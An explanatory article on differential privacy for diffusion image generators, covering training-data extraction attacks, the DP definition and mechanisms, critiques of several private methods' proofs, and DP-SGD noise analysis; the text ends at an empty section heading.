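# Differentially private image generation with diffusion models: why privacy noise lowers image quality, and whether Laplace or Student's t noise does better than Gaussian

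## What does differential privacy promise for an image generator?

A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or Google's Imagen, is a neural network that produces images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A hospital that isn't allowed to share its patients' scans could train a diffusion model on them and share artificial scans instead. This protects the patients only if none of the artificial scans are copies of real ones.

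Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee against this. It limits how much any one training image can influence whatever the hospital releases. To enforce the limit, the trainer adds random noise somewhere between the private images and the release, which also makes the generated images worse. The loss in quality depends on how strict the limit is, where the noise is added, and possibly the shape of the noise. Gaussian noise (the bell curve) is the usual choice. Alternatives are the Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked, and the Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails.

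### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins by ruining pictures. The trainer rescales every pixel value from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1, then runs through 1,000 steps, each of which shrinks the picture's values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. Since a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, one formula leads straight from the clean image x₀ to its noisy version at step t:

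xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

Here n is an image of pure noise, with an independent standard normal value in every position, and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the picture keeps about 28% of its original strength at step 500, and the noise is at 96% of full strength. At step 1,000 the picture keeps 0.6%, and the result looks like static.

Training teaches a network to undo this. The trainer picks a training image, a random step t and a fresh noise image n, mixes them by the formula, and gives the network xₜ and t. The network returns a guess at the noise, n̂. The loss is the squared error ‖n − n̂‖², and the trainer adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent to lower it. Rearranging the formula converts the guess at the noise into a guess at the clean image, x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · n̂) / √aₜ, so the network is called a denoiser whichever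 of the two it outputs.

The denoiser's guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). When the noise is heavy, many different clean images could have produced the same noisy image, so the best guess is a blur. The best guess gets sharper as the noise decreases because fewer candidates remain.

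Generation runs the steps backwards, starting from pure noise at step 1,000. At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise in the image, and the program subtracts a small fraction of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. This repeats until step 0. The early steps determine the picture's layout, and the later ones fill in detail. Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the image, which a second network expands at the end. Its denoiser also receives the user's text prompt.

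### What unprotected models give back

The training loss does not reward a diffusion model for generating new images. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for an image x containing added noise of standard deviation σ, the denoiser that minimises the squared error in training returns a weighted average of only the training images, in which each image xᵢ has a weight proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²). As σ shrinks, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight, so a network that minimised its training loss perfectly could generate only its own training images. Real networks generate new ones because they fall short of that minimum, by an amount that depends on the size of the network, the number of training images and the length of training.

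*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023, usually cited as Carlini et al.) showed that large commercial-scale models sometimes reproduce a training image. The researchers attacked Stable Diffusion, whose training set held 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different random starting noise should give different pictures, so when ten or more of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorised image and compared it with the training set. They found 94 pictures within a strict pixel distance of a training image, and 109 when they included near-copies identified by eye. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject.

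That is a tiny yield from 175 million attempts, and most of the images occurred at least 100 times in the training data, whereas a patient's scan would normally occur once. Two other results in the paper are closer to that case. From Imagen, a larger model, the team recovered 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images it tried, and also 3 of the 500 most unusual images in the training set, each of which occurred only once. The same search on Stable Diffusion, over 10,000 unusual images, found nothing. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs, the team trained 16 models on random halves of the data, generated about a million images, and recovered 1,280 distinct training images, or 2.5% of the collection. After removing 5,275 near-duplicates and training again, the team still recovered 986.

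Nasr and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, membership inference, in which an attacker who already has an image tries to determine whether it was in the training set. Against their CIFAR-10 models, the attack correctly identified 71% of the training images while misidentifying 1% of other images as training images. As image quality improved during training, the attack's success rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%.

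Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, soon repeated the extraction with far less computation and also extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some systems still copied training images after their makers had removed duplicates. These copies were often templates, which kept most of the training image and varied parts of it.

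Later work has mostly studied when memorisation begins. The survey in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) starts from the premise that a model trained for long enough on a small enough dataset shifts from producing novel images to reproducing its training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured this shift on small greyscale faces. Their model needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good faces, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after roughly 300 steps per training image, which is about 300,000 steps for a thousand faces and nearly ten million for 32,768. Stopping training between those two points gives good images without visible copying, and above some model-dependent number of training images the copying never starts.

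Dodson and colleagues found the same contrast at its extremes. A model they trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images produced copies in 92.2% of its samples, while one trained on all 50,000 produced none. The second result is based on only 256 samples, so it doesn't rule out rare copying. Nasr and colleagues extracted 301 training images from about a million samples of a public CIFAR-10 model, roughly one in 3,500, and a test of 256 samples would usually miss copying at that rate.

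Medical datasets are at the dangerous end of this range because they are small. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained models on CT, MRI and X-ray collections of between 242 and 10,000 images. On average the models had memorised 37.2% of the patient data, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies. "Copy" has a looser meaning here than in the Stable Diffusion attack. The team compared compressed numerical summaries of the scans, so that a rotated or flipped duplicate would still count. They set the threshold at the similarity that 5% of training scans reach with their nearest neighbour in a held-out set, so chance resemblance alone should flag about one training scan in twenty. In the knee MRI data, the copies kept the overall anatomy but lost the fine structure. Even after a generous allowance for chance matches,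 most of the synthetic scans were too close to a real patient's for a hospital to release.

Stopping training early and removing duplicate images both reduce memorisation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, correct the generation process while it runs and report a memorisation rate of 0.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. But these results have been shown only for the images, prompts and attacks tested. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered memorised images from the same model without the prompts or access to training data that earlier attacks had relied on. A hospital cannot take back a published model when a new attack appears, so it needs a bound that also covers attacks not yet invented.

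### The definition

Differential privacy gives such a bound by comparing two worlds, one in which a given image is in the training set and one in which it is not. Call a randomised procedure M; here it is the whole of training, and its output is the finished model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

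The two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), form the privacy budget. Epsilon bounds the ratio between the probabilities in the two worlds, and delta is a small additive allowance. Smaller values mean more privacy, and when δ is zero the guarantee is called pure DP. The guarantee concerns only the procedure's output, so it holds however clever the attacker is, even if the attacker already knows every other image in the dataset.

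Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. In some papers this means that one dataset has an extra image, and in others that one image has been replaced with another. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for private image generation, compares twelve methods. In their original form, eight of these used the add-or-remove definition, three used the replacement definition and one used both. Replacing an image amounts to removing one and adding another, so under pure DP an ε for adding or removing becomes at most 2ε for replacing. Privacy budgets based on different definitions are comparable only after this adjustment.

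The same arithmetic applies to repeated pictures. If a photograph occurs 100 times in the training set, removing it completely means removing 100 images, so a pure guarantee of ε for one image weakens to 100ε for that photograph. A guarantee defined for single images would have given almost no formal protection to the heavily duplicated images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion. Similarly, the guarantee for a patient with ten scans weakens to 10ε, unless the trainer defines a record as everything that belongs to one patient.

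δ must also be kept small, because a procedure can have ε = 0 and still expose a patient every time it runs. For example, a procedure that picks one of N patients at random and publishes that patient's scan in full satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N under the replacement definition, since swapping one patient's scan changes the output's distribution by only 1/N. Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022), who trained the first diffusion models with a DP guarantee in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, therefore give the rule of thumb that δ should not exceed 1/N. Gong and colleagues ask for a δ far below 1/N and set it to 1/(N log N), which is a few in a million for 50,000 images.

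### What the budget means to an attacker

The privacy loss of an output o is the logarithm of the ratio Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o]. It measures how strongly o indicates that the dataset was D rather than D′. Under pure DP, the privacy loss lies between −ε and ε for every possible output. If it exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP.

Suppose an attacker holds a photograph, thinks it equally likely that the photograph was or was not in the training set, and then studies the released model as long as they like. By Bayes' rule the odds after looking equal the odds before looking times the ratio of probabilities. The odds start at 1 and the ratio is at most e^ε, so the attacker's confidence that the photograph was there can reach at most

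e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

For ε = 0.1 that is 52.5%, barely above the 50% the attacker started with. It is about 73% for ε = 1, about 95% for ε = 3, and above 99.99% for ε = 10.

A more sceptical attacker ends up less certain. If they first give the photograph a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the training set, their confidence can rise to at most 0.27% at ε = 1, but to as much as 95.7% at ε = 10. A real attack may fall far short of these limits, but at ε = 10 the privacy guarantee alone rules out very little.

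With a positive δ the bound can be restated for membership inference. Let S be the set of all models that would make the attacker answer "yes, it was in there". Then the definition gives

share of members caught ≤ e^ε · share of non-members accused + δ

At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who mislabels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. Nasr and colleagues identified 71% in attacks on their unprotected CIFAR-10 models. At ε = 10, the upper limit given by the inequality exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts this attacker.

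DP hides whether a particular record was in the training data, but it doesn't hide general facts. If a disease has a typical appearance on X-rays, a private model may learn and reproduce it, and people can then use it to draw conclusions about a patient whose scan was never in the data. The same holds for famous faces. Nasr and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion can draw a recognisable Barack Obama that resembles no single training photograph. A guarantee that covers one image at a time does little to prevent this, because the likeness comes from many images.

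### The two basic mechanisms

A mechanism, in this field, is a randomised procedure that releases a quantity with noise fitted to its sensitivity, meaning the most that one record can change it. For a list of numbers f(D) the size of a change can be measured in two ways. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. If adding one image moves two numbers by 3 and by 4, the change is 7 in L1 and 5 in L2. Writing Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the largest possible change in each norm, the Laplace mechanism releases

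f(D) + z, where every coordinate of z has density (1/2b) · exp(−|z|/b) and b = Δ₁/ε

Laplace noise with scale b = Δ₁/ε satisfies pure ε-DP because changing one record shifts the centre of the noise by at most Δ₁, which changes the density at any output by a factor of at most exp(Δ₁/b) = e^ε. For example, one scan changes a hospital's count of scans showing a tumour by at most 1. At ε = 0.5 the scale b is then 2, and the published count will miss the true one by 2 on average.

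The Gaussian mechanism releases

f(D) + z, where every coordinate of z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

This classical formula gives (ε, δ)-DP for ε below 1, and later methods extend and tighten it. The mechanism cannot give pure DP at any σ. If the true value is 0 on one dataset and Δ on a neighboring one, the privacy loss at an output y is Δ(2y − Δ) / 2σ², which grows without limit as y moves into the tail. Outputs that far out are rare, and δ allows for them. In private training, the ratio of σ to the sensitivity is called the noise multiplier.

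### Why a guarantee can survive training and publication

The hospital releases its count, a single number, once. Training an image generator uses the data thousands of times, and the finished model may then produce millions of images. Three properties of DP make it practical to guarantee privacy across this whole process.

Privacy budgets add under composition. If two releases from the same data satisfy ε₁ and ε₂, together they satisfy ε₁ + ε₂, and their deltas add likewise. For many small releases, this sum overestimates the privacy loss. If we allow a slightly larger δ, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases.

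Amplification by subsampling reduces the ε of each training step. Suppose a step uses a random batch that includes each image with probability q. An image outside the batch cannot affect that step, so a step that satisfies ε-differential privacy on its batch satisfies it on the whole dataset with the smaller value ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With ε = 1 and q = 0.01, this is 0.017. By composition, the values for successive steps add up, so a thousand such steps total about 17, compared with 1,000 for steps over the full data. DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, adds Gaussian noise to the gradients at every step and depends on both amplification and composition.

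Finally, post-processing a private output uses no additional privacy budget, as long as it doesn't go back to the private data. Once a denoiser's weights satisfy (ε, δ)-DP, its owner can generate any number of images, discard the ugly ones, and publish the weights under the same guarantee. That guarantee limits an attacker with 175 million samples just as much as one with a single sample and the weights.

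### Diffusion noise and privacy noise

The Gaussian noise used in a diffusion model does not by itself guarantee privacy for the training images. During training, the trainer adds noise to a picture, has the network predict either the exact noise or the clean picture, and computes the loss from the correct answer. Information about the clean picture therefore flows into the weights at every step. The noise that generation starts from is unrelated to any training image, so it doesn't protect them either. Every diffusion model that Nasr and colleagues attacked was trained with diffusion noise throughout.

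Privacy noise is added where information about the private images would otherwise pass through unchanged, and its size depends on the sensitivity and the privacy budget. The network is not trained to predict this noise, and no later step subtracts it. In the system of Dockhorn and colleagues, a single training step adds diffusion noise to the images and privacy noise to the sum of the gradients they produce. The notation makes the two easier to confuse, since papers commonly use σ for the size of either noise and ε for both diffusion noise and the privacy budget.

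### How researchers score the pictures

To say what the privacy noise costs, one needs a number for image quality. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Inception-v3, a network that other researchers trained to classify photographs, turns every real and every generated image into a list of features. The features of the real images have a mean m and a covariance matrix C, those of the generated images m′ and C′, and

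FID = ‖m − m′‖² + trace(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better, and zero means that the features of the generated and reference images have the same means and covariances. On CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues' model scored 3.17 against the training set and 5.24 against the test set, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which reference images were used.

FID combines image quality and variety in one number, while precision and recall measure them separately. In the version Gong and colleagues use, precision is the share of generated images whose nearest real image lies within a set distance in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that have a generated image within that distance. A generator that produced the same flawless portrait ten thousand times would have perfect precision but almost no recall.

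Downstream accuracy measures how useful the generated images are. Researchers train a classifier only on generated images, then test it on real ones. This is often the most important measure for a hospital that wants to share data for training diagnostic software. Accuracy can stay high even when the images look poor, because a classifier needs only the features that distinguish the classes. Gong and colleagues found that several earlier studies had chosen the best classifier by its score on the private test images, which inflates the result and breaks the privacy guarantee.

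## Where can the privacy noise be added, and does a diffusion model's own noise count?

Privacy noise can be added in four places: to the private scans themselves, to a numerical summary of the whole collection, to the gradients during training, or to the steps that generate each picture. Anything computed from the noisy result keeps the same privacy guarantee (the post-processing property), so where the noise is added determines who handles unprotected data. If the hospital adds noise to each scan before sharing it, even the people who train the model never see the original. If noise is added only during generation, the hospital can publish the pictures but must not release the scans or any model trained on them without protection.

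Where the noise is added also determines how much the guarantee requires, because the noise scales with one scan's influence on the result. A scan fully determines its own pixels but contributes only 1/60,000 of an average over 60,000 scans. None of the twelve methods that Gong and colleagues compare adds noise to individual images. Eight add it during training, mostly to gradients, and two add it to summary features. DP-FETA adds it first to averaged images and then to gradients. Private Evolution adds it to a count of which pictures from a public generator lie closest to the private ones.

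### Noise on the pixels

When each image receives its own noise before the images are combined, the noise has to hide a swap of that image for any other. This stricter guarantee is called local differential privacy. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels. With pixel values from −1 to 1, two images can differ by at most 2 in each of 784 pixels, so the L2 sensitivity is 2 · √784 = 56. At ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical Gaussian formula gives a standard deviation of 56 · 4.84, or about 271 per pixel. The pixel values themselves span a range of only 2.

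The classical formula overshoots somewhat. The privacy of a Gaussian mechanism depends only on μ, its sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of its noise, and the smallest δ that holds for a given ε is

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving this for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives μ = 0.27, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 209.

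Diffusion models don't normally use this much noise. In EDM, a common recipe published by Karras and colleagues in 2022, the noise level runs from 0.002 to 80. One copy of an MNIST digit with noise at level 80 has a μ of 0.7, or an ε of about 2.9, and looks like pure static. Training mostly uses far less noise. The median level is 0.3, which gives a μ of 187 and provides no useful privacy guarantee.

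A generator trained on privatised images has to learn the digits by combining many noisy images. If the noise has a standard deviation of 271, averaging all 60,000 MNIST images would still leave noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 on every pixel, which is more than half the range of pixel values. The generator also needs to learn the variety of digit shapes, which is much harder to estimate than an average digit.

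Reshetova, Chen and Özgür (2023), in *Training Generative Models from Privatized Data via Entropic Optimal Transport*, trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, on images privatised in this way. An ordinary GAN trained only on noisy digits would learn to produce noisy digits. They therefore added a penalty on the mutual information between the generated images and the noisy ones, matched to the known shape of the noise. They proved that with unlimited data and a flexible enough generator, the best solution is the distribution of the clean images, even though no individual image can be recovered.

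On a toy problem, the generator recovered a half-circle in the plane from 400,000 points with noise added for ε = 5, but those points have an L2 sensitivity of only √2. On MNIST, the method produced imperfect but recognisable digits at ε = 35 and δ = 10⁻⁴. Shrinking each image to a Euclidean length of at most 20 lowered the sensitivity from 56 to 40, and rough digits then appeared at ε = 30 and ε = 25. At smaller ε, the pictures were noisy or badly eroded, yet even an ε of 25 is far too large to usefully limit an attacker's confidence. A larger dataset would help, since the theoretical error falls with the square root of the number of images. A diffusion model might also do better than a GAN, but it would have to learn from the same noisy images.

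### Noise on a summary of the dataset

DP-MERF avoids most of this noise by reducing the dataset to one list of numbers. It converts each image into a list of random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of randomly weighted sums of the image's pixels. It scales each list to have a Euclidean norm of at most 1, averages the lists over all m images, and adds Gaussian noise to the average. Replacing one image can move the average by at most 2/m, and Gong and colleagues show that the same bound holds for adding or removing one.

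For 60,000 images at ε just under 1, the classical formula gives a standard deviation of 0.00016 per feature. With the 10,000 features that Gong and colleagues use, the noise vector has a length of about 0.016, while the average can have a length of up to 1. A generator then learns to produce images whose average features match the noisy average. Training doesn't use the private images again, so it can run for any number of steps without using more of the privacy budget.

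The summary itself causes most of DP-MERF's loss in quality. In *dp-promise*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran DP-MERF's published code on MNIST and measured an FID of 104.4 without privacy noise, 105.6 at ε = 10, 110.9 at ε = 1 and 133.3 at ε = 0.2. The diffusion model of Dockhorn and colleagues, trained with noise on its gradients, went from 2.0 without privacy to 4.4, 22.4 and 60.8 at the same budgets. Its images scored better throughout, but from no privacy to ε = 0.2 its FID rose about thirtyfold, while DP-MERF's rose by about a quarter.

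Many different collections of pictures can fit the same average, and matching it can lead to mode collapse, where the generator's outputs are too similar. Two other methods change what DP-MERF releases. DP-NTK takes its features from the gradients of a neural network, which describe an image's visible content better. DP-Kernel adds the noise to the training loss, which measures the distance between the real and generated distributions. At very small privacy budgets, these summaries can still be better for training classifiers. At ε = 0.2, a classifier trained on DP-MERF's digits reached 79.0% accuracy on real ones, compared with 71.2% for the private diffusion model tuned for FID, although a version tuned for accuracy reached 84.6%.

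### dp-promise: counting the diffusion noise

DP-SGD adds privacy noise to the gradients even when the images already contain heavy diffusion noise. Wang and colleagues argue that this is wasteful because a heavily noised image is already private.

They treat the noising formula xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n as a Gaussian mechanism. An image with d pixel values between −1 and 1 has a sensitivity of at most 2√d, so one noisy copy at step t has

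μ = 2 · √(d · aₜ / (1 − aₜ))

dp-promise divides training at a step S. In its first phase, the network learns the heavily noised steps from S to 1,000 by ordinary training, without clipping or privacy noise. In its second phase, it learns the remaining steps with DP-SGD. For MNIST, the researchers set S to 900. At that step the noise is about 60 times as strong as what remains of the picture, so a single copy has a μ of about 0.9, too much for a total ε of 1. But each batch holds only 32 of the 60,000 images, and the first phase passes through the data only three times. With amplification by subsampling, their formula gives a μ of about 0.05 for the whole phase, a small part of the 0.27 that ε = 1 allows.

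Wang and colleagues report better FIDs for dp-promise than for earlier methods at the same nominal budgets. On CIFAR-10, dp-promise scored 17.9 at ε = 10 and 21.8 at ε = 1, compared with 19.8 and 26.5 for the best competitor at each budget. On 64 by 64 pixel faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it scored 25.3 at ε = 10, compared with 46.5 for Dockhorn and colleagues' method with public pretraining.

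The first phase may explain little of this. In a separate test at ε = 10, the researchers removed it, and the FID rose only from 2.3 to 2.5 on MNIST and from 6.5 to 6.8 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They had lowered S to 800 for this test to give the phase a larger role. They did not repeat the test on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, so the first phase could matter more there. dp-promise also freezes some layers before private training, which reduces the noise in the network, and the researchers chose its settings separately from those of its competitors.

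### Why the privacy proof fails

A Gaussian mechanism protects an image only if its noise stays secret. Gong and colleagues point out that training also uses the noise n, as the correct answer in the loss. Anyone who knows xₜ, n and t can recover the original exactly:

x₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · n) / √aₜ

Post-processing covers calculations that use only xₜ. The gradient in the first phase also uses n, so it carries information about x₀ that the privacy analysis leaves out. Gong and colleagues conclude that dp-promise does not strictly satisfy DP and exclude it from their benchmark. Patel, Zhang and Wang raise the same objection in *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* (2025).

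The objection to the proof is sound, but it does not show how much the model leaks. At step 900, the picture affects the correct answer only about one sixtieth as strongly as it would affect a clean copy, so the leak could be small. But without clipping or secret noise, nothing bounds the leak, and the stated ε is unproven. dp-promise's scores should therefore not count as results at ε = 10 or ε = 1, though later comparisons of private generators still list them that way.

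A valid version would add the noise once, discard the noise values, and train only on the noisy copy. Patel and colleagues do this for institutions, such as hospitals, that want to train together. Each institution adds noise to its images up to step t₀ and sends only the noisy copies to a server. The server trains a shared denoiser on these copies as if they were clean images, so training doesn't require the original noise. Each institution also trains its own denoiser for the last t₀ steps and keeps it secret. The shared denoiser generates a noisy image, and the institution's own denoiser then cleans it.

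The guarantee for the shared denoiser is valid, but it has the same problem as pixel noise. For MNIST images of length at most 10, noised to step 400, Patel and colleagues calculate an ε of 95 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They suggest protecting single pixels instead, which lowers ε to 5.2. But a face or a tumour covers many pixels, and they calculate an ε of 72 for protecting just ten.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment used even less noise. At t₀ = 100, a shared copy keeps about 95% of the picture's original strength, and ε is 45 for a single pixel. For a whole picture with pixel values near the extremes, their formula gives an ε above 50,000. Collaboration using these almost unprotected images improved the FID for classes that were rare in an institution's own data from 23.67 to 17.31, close to the 15.60 of a model trained on the pooled originals.

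### DPGEN: random answers drawn from private data

DPGEN (Chen et al., 2022) trains a network to predict the direction from a noisy image back to a clean one. It hides the true clean image using randomised response, a standard privacy mechanism in which a respondent sometimes gives a random answer instead of the true one. Out of k candidates, DPGEN picks the true image with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) and each of the others with probability 1 / (e^ε + k − 1). With ten candidates and ε = 1, it picks the true image 23% of the time.

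Randomised response satisfies pure ε-DP if the list of possible answers is fixed in advance without using private data. In DPGEN, however, the candidates are other images from the private training set, so with medical data the mechanism would hide one patient's scan by showing another's.

Dockhorn and colleagues used this to prove that DPGEN is not private. Their proof compares two datasets without duplicates that differ only in their first image, x₁ in one and x₁′ in the other. The mechanism returns x₁ with positive probability on the first dataset but never on the second, where x₁ is not among the candidates. Pure DP requires the first probability to be at most e^ε times the second, which is zero, so no finite ε satisfies it. An attacker who sees x₁ in the output knows that it was in the data.

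They also confirmed from the published code that DPGEN draws the candidates from the private training images. They found two more errors. DPGEN selects the candidates nearest to the noisy image, and this selection depends on private data. The network also receives the noisy image as input, and the analysis omits the resulting privacy loss. A fixed public list of candidates would repair the randomised response, but it is hard to construct a short list that suits every possible private image. Wang and colleagues left DPGEN out of their comparison because its privacy analysis is incorrect.

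### Noise in the generation steps

Many samplers add fresh noise at each generation step, and no training loss uses that noise as a target. It can serve as privacy noise if it is not published. Cheng, Kim and Park (2026) work out the privacy guarantee it gives in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*.

For a trained neural network, nobody knows how to calculate how much one training image can change its output. Cheng and colleagues replace it with an empirical denoiser, the weighted average of training images that minimises the training loss. They multiply each image by its weight and scale the result down if its length exceeds a threshold C. They also replace the usual normalising factor, which depends on the private data, with a constant. With N images, one image can then change the average by at most 2C/N. A step that lowers the noise level from t to t − Δt adds fresh noise of standard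 deviation √(2tΔt), and with the constant set to 1 its privacy cost is

μₜ = (2C/N) · √(2Δt / t³)

The total μ is the square root of the sum of the squares of these per-step values. On the EDM schedule, μₜ grows roughly as 1/t as the noise level falls. A step at noise level 0.1 has about 66 times the μ of a step at level 5, so the last steps, which add fine detail, account for nearly all the privacy loss. When every CIFAR-10 image contributed to every step, generating one recognisable picture resulted in an ε of about 200. Stopping early enough to keep ε near 1 left a picture that looked like pure noise.

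Two changes make the privacy budget manageable. First, each new picture uses a small random set of private images, for example 25 of the 50,000. A private image has more influence within such a small set, but most pictures don't use it. The sampler keeps the same 25 images for the whole picture, because drawing a new set at every step kept changing the content and the picture never settled. Subsampling therefore amplifies privacy only once per picture, after the privacy losses from all its steps have been combined.

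Second, a denoiser trained on public images takes over before the steps that would use the most privacy budget. The private sampler runs for 55% to 70% of the schedule, and at 65% the noise level is about 0.5. The program then adds some noise back, and the public denoiser finishes the image. Both operations are post-processing, so they use none of the budget. The denoiser was trained on ImageNet photographs for CIFAR-10 and on a separate collection of faces for CelebA.

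For 50,000 generated pictures, Cheng and colleagues report an FID of 27.1 on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 11, and 25.67 on CelebA at an ε of about 6.8. These scores are much worse than those of the best alternatives. In their comparison, two diffusion models trained with DP-SGD after public pretraining reach FIDs of 9.8 and 8.4 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, and Private Evolution reaches 7.87 at ε = 0.67.

Much of the quality seems to come from the public model. With a handoff at 55%, the certified ε was at most 0.3, and the FID was 30.4 after the researchers added back more noise. Cutting the privacy budget to less than a thirtieth worsened the FID by about three points. Using fewer private images per picture improved the FID, which the researchers attribute to the erratic empirical denoiser having less influence.

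As Cheng and colleagues describe it, a related 2023 method by Sehwag and colleagues splits the private data into k separate parts, trains an ordinary diffusion model on each, and averages the models' clipped outputs during generation. One private image affects only one of the k models, so the sensitivity is C/k. Like Cheng and colleagues, Sehwag and colleagues use a public model for the late steps. But a large k leaves few images for each model, which is a serious problem for a small medical collection. They also left open how the privacy loss adds up over many released pictures. Cheng and colleagues train nothing on the private data and give a guarantee for all 50,000 pictures together.

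Wei and colleagues studied how much privacy is provided by discrete diffusion itself, which corrupts data by randomly switching values between categories instead of adding Gaussian noise. They found that privacy leakage is concentrated at particular stages of generation. Their analysis does not apply directly to the Gaussian steps of an ordinary image generator, and a sampler that uses Laplace noise in its steps would also need its own analysis.

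Cheng and colleagues' guarantee covers only the pictures their sampler produces, not a neural denoiser trained on the same private images. Each additional picture also uses more of the privacy budget, which does not happen with DP-SGD, so the hospital must decide in advance how many to release.

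## Why does private training need so much noise?

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient at every training step, and in a diffusion model that noise is often larger than the gradient. The size of the noise depends on the number of network weights, training steps and training images.

### One step of DP-SGD

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the change in the loss for a small change in that weight. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of images and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. A single unusual image can have an enormous gradient, so the average has no fixed sensitivity and no fixed amount of noise could hide that image. DP-SGD, which Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, put into its standard form, first limits the length of each image's gradient. With N images and an expected batch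 size of B, one step goes as follows:

1. The trainer includes each image in the batch independently with probability q = B/N.
2. For each image i in the batch, the trainer computes a separate gradient gᵢ.
3. The trainer multiplies gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖₂), which shortens any gradient longer than the clipping threshold C to length C.
4. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients, then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
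5. The trainer divides the result by B and uses it to update the weights.

In a diffusion model, the diffusion noise enters at step 2 and the privacy noise at step 4.

Adding or removing one image changes the sum by at most C, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C. The noise is also proportional to C, so the privacy guarantee depends only on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps, not on C.

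Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, and early methods of adding up the privacy loss overestimated the total. For q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier composition theorem gave an ε of 9.34 after 100 passes through the data and 24.22 after 400. Abadi and colleagues introduced a method that tracks the privacy loss of Gaussian noise more closely. It gave 1.26 and 2.55 for the same training runs, so four times as many steps only doubled ε. Newer methods lower the figure for 100 passes to about 0.9, but ε still grows with the square root of the number of steps.

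### How long the noise vector is

After the division by B, each entry of the noise has standard deviation σC/B. A network with p weights has p such entries, so the expected squared length of the noise is p(σC/B)², and its length is about

σC√p / B

The average of the clipped gradients is at most C long, and usually shorter because gradients from different images point in different directions. With C = 1 and B = 4,096, the noise is 0.32σ long for a network with 1.75 million weights and 2.4σ long for one with 100 million.

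The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a network with twice as many parameters gets noise that is 41% longer. Dockhorn and colleagues write that the length grows linearly, but this is true only of the squared length.

For MNIST, they used C = 1, a batch size of 4,096 and a network of 1.75 million weights. The table gives their noise multipliers and the resulting noise lengths, with a hypothetical network of 100 million weights for comparison.

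| ε | Noise multiplier σ | Noise length, 1.75 million weights | Noise length, 100 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.49 | 0.80 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 5.9 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 82.5 | 27 | 201 |

At ε = 1, the noise vector is about six times as long as the longest possible average gradient. In many dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the update typically points at least 80 degrees away from the average gradient.

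Training can still work because the noise is spread over 1.75 million directions. Along the gradient's direction, its standard deviation is only 18.3/4,096, or 0.0045. The noise is also independent from step to step, so it partly cancels over thousands of steps, while the gradients add up if they keep pointing in similar directions.

An attacker who knows a patient's scan can compute its gradient and only has to look for a shift in that one direction. But the trainer has to protect every possible scan, and their gradients could point anywhere, so the trainer adds equal noise in all p directions.

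### Steps, images and the privacy budget

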